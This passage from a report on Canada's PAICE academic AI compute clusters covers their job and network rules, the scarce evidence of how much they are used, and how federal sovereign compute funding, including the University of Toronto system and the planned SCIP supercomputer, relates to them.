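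Because of the 24-hour limit, a ten-day training run on TamIA needs at least ten jobs. The program has to save its state before each job ends, and the next job, which may have to wait in the queue, has to load that state and continue. The same run needs two jobs on Vulcan. Short limits do help other users, since no one on TamIA has to wait a week for a single job to finish.

Killarney users have more choice, but they can also make more mistakes. A job that does not request a GPU gets none, and one that requests a GPU without naming the model gets an L40S. The Vector Institute also warns against requesting too much memory. If a job uses one GPU but requests all of a node's memory, nobody else can use the node's other three GPUs. The institute suggests 128 gigabytes for each L40S, a quarter of the node's total.

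Where jobs don't have open internet access, researchers have to copy models and data onto the cluster before the job starts. Vulcan lets jobs reach a list of approved sites, and users can ask the support team to add others. Mila describes a similar workaround for Weights & Biases, an online service for tracking experiments, but recommends its offline mode. In online mode, the logging program can hang after training finishes and occupy the GPUs until the job runs out of time.

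The limits on foreign connections are security measures, at least on Killarney. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says the Vector Institute blocks traffic to and from countries identified in the federal government's cyber threat assessment. TamIA accepts connections only from Canada, which is simpler to enforce but less convenient for a student at a conference abroad.

### Evidence of use

There appear to be no public figures on how busy the PAICE clusters are, how long jobs wait or how many people use them. The partners probably have some, since the 2022 operating plan included monitoring of the systems, the allocation process and user statistics, along with measures of whether underrepresented groups were getting equitable access. TamIA also has a portal where users can check how much of their GPUs and memory their jobs are using.

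The annual reports do not provide the missing information. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) covers the year that ended on 31 March 2025, the day TamIA opened. For the following year, the Vector Institute reported a threefold increase in computing capacity from Killarney, 1,488 researchers in its community, and 451 papers at major conferences and in leading journals. It did not say how many of those researchers or papers were connected to Killarney.

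Research papers don't help much either, because few seem to name a PAICE cluster. Mila asks users to acknowledge the Alliance, their regional partner and the institute that manages the cluster, so a researcher can follow the instructions without naming TamIA or Killarney. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) acknowledges computing resources from the Alliance and Mila, which could be TamIA but could equally be a general cluster and Mila's own machines.

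*Nahual* (2026), on a model that handles both language and atoms, is also unclear about whether it used Killarney. Its acknowledgements thank SciNet, the Alliance and the Vector Institute's sponsors, which would fit Killarney, but SciNet also runs Trillium. Nvidia supplied computing for the experiments as well. One contributor had an AI safety award from CIFAR, but this doesn't show that safety researchers are using PAICE.

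In the 2025 competition for time on the general clusters, applicants asked for 491,353 core-years (a core-year is one processor core for one year) and received 416,260, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which also published the figures for each cluster. PAICE has no such record of unmet demand, because professors get a target based on their tier and aren't asked how much computing they need.

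## The clusters and the sovereign compute strategy, 2024 to 2026

The federal government funded PAICE before it had a sovereign compute strategy. ISED signed the PAICE agreement with the Alliance in 2022, and the government announced the first money for Université Laval's cluster a few weeks before Budget 2024 promised $2 billion for AI computing. No published agreement gives any of that $2 billion to PAICE by name, but the Alliance and the three institutes have all since received some of it for similar purposes.

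### Where the $2 billion goes

The government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *The Alliance applauds the Federal government’s launch of the Canadian Sovereign AI* lists its three parts:

- up to $700 million to attract private investment in Canadian AI data centres;
- $1 billion for public supercomputing;
- up to $300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps Canadian companies buy computing time.

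Academics stand to benefit mainly from the $1 billion. Most of it was for a large new supercomputer that would take years to build, so the government set aside up to $200 million to expand existing public systems sooner. The Alliance said that money could be distributed through the AI institutes, the National Research Council or the Alliance itself.

Four agreements followed, all starting on 1 April 2025:

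| Recipient | Federal contribution | End date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amii | $19,728,023 | March 2029 | A research cluster; health data for AI |
| Mila | $19,728,023 | March 2029 | A research cluster |
| Vector Institute | $19,728,023 | March 2029 | A research cluster |
| The Alliance | $83,558,934 | March 2028 | Computing capacity, data infrastructure, software and training |

They add up to $142.7 million. If all of it comes from the $200 million, about $57 million is left, and there seems to be no public account of where that went.

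### What the institutes have bought

The institutes' agreements total $59.2 million, about one and a half times the federal budget for PAICE. ISED gave each institute exactly the same amount, which makes it a little more likely that the partners also split the earlier PAICE money evenly.

The Government of Canada's record of the Vector Institute's agreement lists the expected result as an additional "AI research computing cluster" for researchers and industry, and the records for Amii and Mila use the same wording. This suggests new clusters rather than more nodes for Vulcan, TamIA and Killarney. It also suggests a wider group of users, since none of PAICE's four tiers is for companies. The three institutes do not appear to have published what they bought with the money, where it is or how they will divide the time on it.

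TamIA gained 220 GPUs within about a year of opening. This growth is better explained by the original plan than by Mila's new funding, because Université Laval had planned for 75 servers from the start and the cluster now has 73. The new funding could have paid for some of the GPUs, since Government of Canada records show that Mila's agreement began the day after TamIA opened.

A more likely use of the money is the second AI cluster that Université Laval has been building with Mila and the Vector Institute. It would be a new research cluster, as the agreements require, and the two institutes have $39.5 million between them. This is an inference, because the federal records do not give a site for either institute's machine.

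Mila also plans a research hub in LaSalle, a borough of Montréal, with Hypertec, a computer maker, and 5C, a data-centre company. Their announcement put the total investment at up to $250 million (Mila, 2025). The partners intend to offer computing to researchers, startups and entrepreneurs, which fits the agreement's mention of industry. The federal contribution would cover less than 8% of the total investment, and no published source connects it to the hub.

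The Vector Institute does not appear to have expanded Killarney with its money. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada still listed 752 GPUs for Killarney in August 2026. In its report for the year to March 2026, the Vector Institute called Killarney its "first national AI cluster" and mentioned no second one. The institute modernised its private cluster, Bon Echo, using GPUs it already had.

Vulcan, in Edmonton, grew by 188 L40S GPUs after September 2025, while Amii's $19.7 million agreement was in force. Amii may have paid for them with that money, but L40S cards are much cheaper than H100s, so 188 of them would probably not use it all. Some of the money may not be for GPUs, since the Government of Canada lists preparing health data for AI among the purposes of the program that funds Amii.

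The price of the University of Toronto's new system gives a rough idea of what the institutes could afford. The university expected to spend $40 million on twice the GPU capacity of Trillium, which has 252 H100s. That is about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, including some storage. At that price, each institute's $19.7 million would buy the equivalent of about 250 H100s, or 750 across all three. PAICE has 388 H100s and H200s, so the new clusters could have about twice its capacity for training large models. They would have less if the institutes also use the money for staff and electricity over the four years.

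### The new system at the University of Toronto

The Alliance has been more open about its plans. According to the Government of Canada, the Alliance's agreement covers more than hardware. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Accelerated AI Investments* lists six areas of work, including a pilot network for storing data at several institutions, a prototype platform for finding and sharing research data, and long-term support for research software. For hardware, the Alliance offered up to $40 million in 2025–26 and invited proposals from the seven institutions that run the general national clusters.

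The University of Toronto received the full $42.5 million, which Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, announced on 28 November 2025. The award provides $40 million for equipment and $2.5 million over the following two years for staff and operations, according to the university's *AI compute infrastructure at U of T receives $42.5 million federal investment*. The university is adding $100,000. This one system thus takes up about half of the Alliance's $83.6 million and costs the federal government more than it budgeted for all three PAICE clusters.

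This system is separate from Killarney, although SciNet is involved in both. Vector Institute researchers get priority on Killarney, while Solomon described the new system as a resource for industry and for researchers across Canada, including those at small universities and research hospitals. BetaKit's *Feds commit $42.5 million to expand AI compute infrastructure* reported that the university plans to put it beside Trillium in a data centre in Vaughan, north of Toronto, and to spend most of the money on Nvidia GPUs. The Alliance has presented it as an addition to the national clusters, so researchers will probably apply for time on it as they would for those clusters, not through PAICE's tiers.

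Timothy Chan, an associate vice-president of the university, told BetaKit that training models with billions of parameters "was not possible before in the Canadian academic ecosystem". Solomon spoke of hundreds of billions. A standard estimate helps to check both statements. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, and a common rule of thumb calls for at least 20 tokens per parameter. Suppose that the new system equals 504 H100s, and that each does 400 trillion operations a second in practice. If one group had the whole system, training would take:

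| Model size | Training text | Memory needed | Time on the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion tokens | 112 GB | 8 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1,120 GB | 34 days |
| 200 billion parameters | 4 trillion tokens | 3,200 GB | 9 months |

Chan's statement is too strong. By the same estimate, TamIA's 308 GPUs could train the smallest model in about 13 hours. Solomon's is right about memory, since the system could easily hold a model with 200 billion parameters, but no university will give one group a national machine for nine months. Developers of commercial models also use many more tokens per parameter than the estimate assumes, which lengthens training. Researchers are more likely to use the system to adapt existing very large models, or to train models of up to a few tens of billions of parameters.

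The system is probably not running yet. The university expected to finish it by spring 2026, but in August SciNet's website still listed 252 GPUs for Trillium and did not list a new AI cluster. SciNet's status notices up to early November mention several of its machines, but no new one. The equipment may have arrived, since SciNet might not list a machine that it was still testing, but there is no sign that it is open to researchers.

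### The large public supercomputer

Under the much larger AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP), ISED plans to give one applicant about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27, to design, build and run a public AI supercomputer. In late November 2025, BetaKit had reported a figure of up to $705 million. The money comes from Budget 2024 and Budget 2025, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. If half of the $890 million were spent on equipment at the Toronto price, it would buy the equivalent of about 5,600 H100s. The real number may be lower, because ISED warned applicants that GPU prices had risen sharply.

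The Government of Canada opened the call on 15 April 2026 (*Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026), and it closed on 1 June. Only universities and non-profits could lead a bid, though companies could join as partners. Queen's University and Simon Fraser University had already agreed to bid together (Rideout, *Queen’s and Simon Fraser University partner to strengthen Canada’s supercomputing capabilities*, 2026). ISED is expected to choose the winner early in 2027.

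Under ISED's *Program guide*, the winner should aim to offer significant service 18 months after signing an agreement. That would be the second half of 2028 at the earliest, when the PAICE clusters will be more than three years old. It could well be later, since Parliament still has to approve the money for SCIP, and the PAICE partners chose their machines 1.75 years behind schedule, mainly because of procurement.

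ISED seems to have tried to prevent a repeat of those delays. It asked bidders for proof of their power supply and for any existing agreements with suppliers. Technical execution counts for 60% of the score and the program's priorities for 40%. ISED assesses the deployment plan, the availability of hardware and the readiness of the building in both parts, so a bidder with GPUs on order and an empty, powered hall has a big advantage over one with a more original design.

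ISED split the work into two layers. The winner of the call will run the build layer, which consists of the building, the hardware and the system software. A separate provider will run the national service layer, which includes user accounts, training and the helpdesk. The two will share responsibility for cybersecurity and for managing who can log in.

ISED assigned the allocation of computing time to the service layer, while the build layer operates the scheduler. This matters to academics because the organisation that owns the machine will not decide how much of it each group gets. On PAICE, by contrast, the institutes help manage the clusters and also grant projects to their own affiliates. ISED's call did not name the service provider, but the Alliance is the obvious candidate because it already supplies accounts and support for PAICE and the general clusters.

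Bidders also had to plan for some industrial use, possibly with company fees helping to maintain and expand the system. ISED set no percentage for this use and published no rule for dividing the academic share. The criteria don't mention Canada CIFAR AI Chairs or give priority to the institutes. A professor who now competes for a tenth of Vulcan could get much more computing time on the new machine, but the service provider could also introduce access tiers like those on PAICE.

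ISED wants the supercomputer to work as part of the existing national system, with compatible accounts, security and allocation, and not as "a standalone asset". It does not name PAICE or say whether the three clusters should continue once the new machine opens. One practical reason to keep them is that running thousands of small experiments on a supercomputer meant for very large jobs is expensive, and Vulcan's L40S cards handle such experiments well.

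### How sovereign PAICE is

ISED's guide also defines sovereign computing specifically enough to apply the definition to the existing clusters. A sovereign system must be in Canada and under Canadian governance, and its data, operations and decisions must remain in the country. ISED divides this into four requirements, and PAICE does well on most of them.

ISED's first requirement concerns data. All three clusters store their data at Canadian universities, and two restrict connections from abroad. The second requirement is that Canadians own the equipment or control it by contract. Université Laval bought TamIA. The legal owners of Vulcan and Killarney are harder to establish, but all the likely ones are Canadian. The third requirement is that Canadian institutions decide who can use the system and for what, which they do through the tiers.

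PAICE is weakest on the fourth requirement, a resilient supply chain. All 2,068 of its GPUs are from Nvidia, an American company. Killarney also uses Dell servers, Intel processors and VAST Data storage, all from American companies. This does not disqualify PAICE under ISED's definition, which allows foreign-made components and asks for Canadian integration and support "when possible". ISED could hardly have been stricter, since the winner of the SCIP call will almost certainly need foreign GPUs too.

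Still, the definition requires safeguards against a foreign party cutting off access. If the United States blocked GPU exports, the cards in Edmonton would keep working, but the managers might be unable to get spare parts, software updates or replacements. PAICE is therefore fairly secure while its current hardware lasts, but it depends on foreign suppliers after that.

ISED also asked SCIP bidders how Canadian experts would get the right to inspect proprietary code so they could review changes to firmware, the software built into a device. No public evidence indicates that PAICE's managers have such rights over Nvidia's code. They would probably find this part of the test the hardest to pass.

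PAICE nevertheless meets the definition more clearly than the first project funded under the strategy. The government promised up to $240 million to help Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, buy computing capacity at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The Logic reported that CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, was building the centre. The machines would be in Canada, but an American company would run them. ISED wrote its definition for SCIP and does not apply it to the rest of the strategy.

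### Later decisions and academic users

Much of the newer money is for companies. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) awarded $66 million from the $300 million Access Fund to 44 projects by small and medium-sized companies, and later in the year it raised the fund's total to $1 billion. Budget 2026 also pledged 500 megawatts of domestic AI computing, about 2,300 times the rated power of TamIA's GPUs, mainly for commercial use.

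Canada's entry into Europe's supercomputing network on 30 October 2026 may matter more to academics. If it lets them apply for time on large European machines, they could start big projects before SCIP's supercomputer opens. They would then depend on computers outside Canada, which the sovereign strategy was meant to avoid. This matters little for open research on public data.

The national AI strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", affects PAICE more directly because it expands the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program. In *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), Mila welcomed the expansion, but all the chairs at an institute share a fixed 45% of its PAICE cluster. On Killarney, for example, an increase from 41 chairs to 50 would cut each chair's estimated target from about 8 GPUs to fewer than 7. New chairs therefore leave existing ones with fewer GPUs unless the institutes add machines or change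 the percentages.

Mila's statement mentions no new money for the institutes themselves, and some of their current funding will end soon. In March 2025 the Government of Canada extended an older agreement with the Vector Institute by a year, to 2026–27. ISED's PAICE agreement with the Alliance also ends in March 2027. The institutes' $59.2 million remains available for two years after that, but ISED awarded it for additional clusters, and no public document states whether the institutes may use it to keep Vulcan, TamIA and Killarney running.
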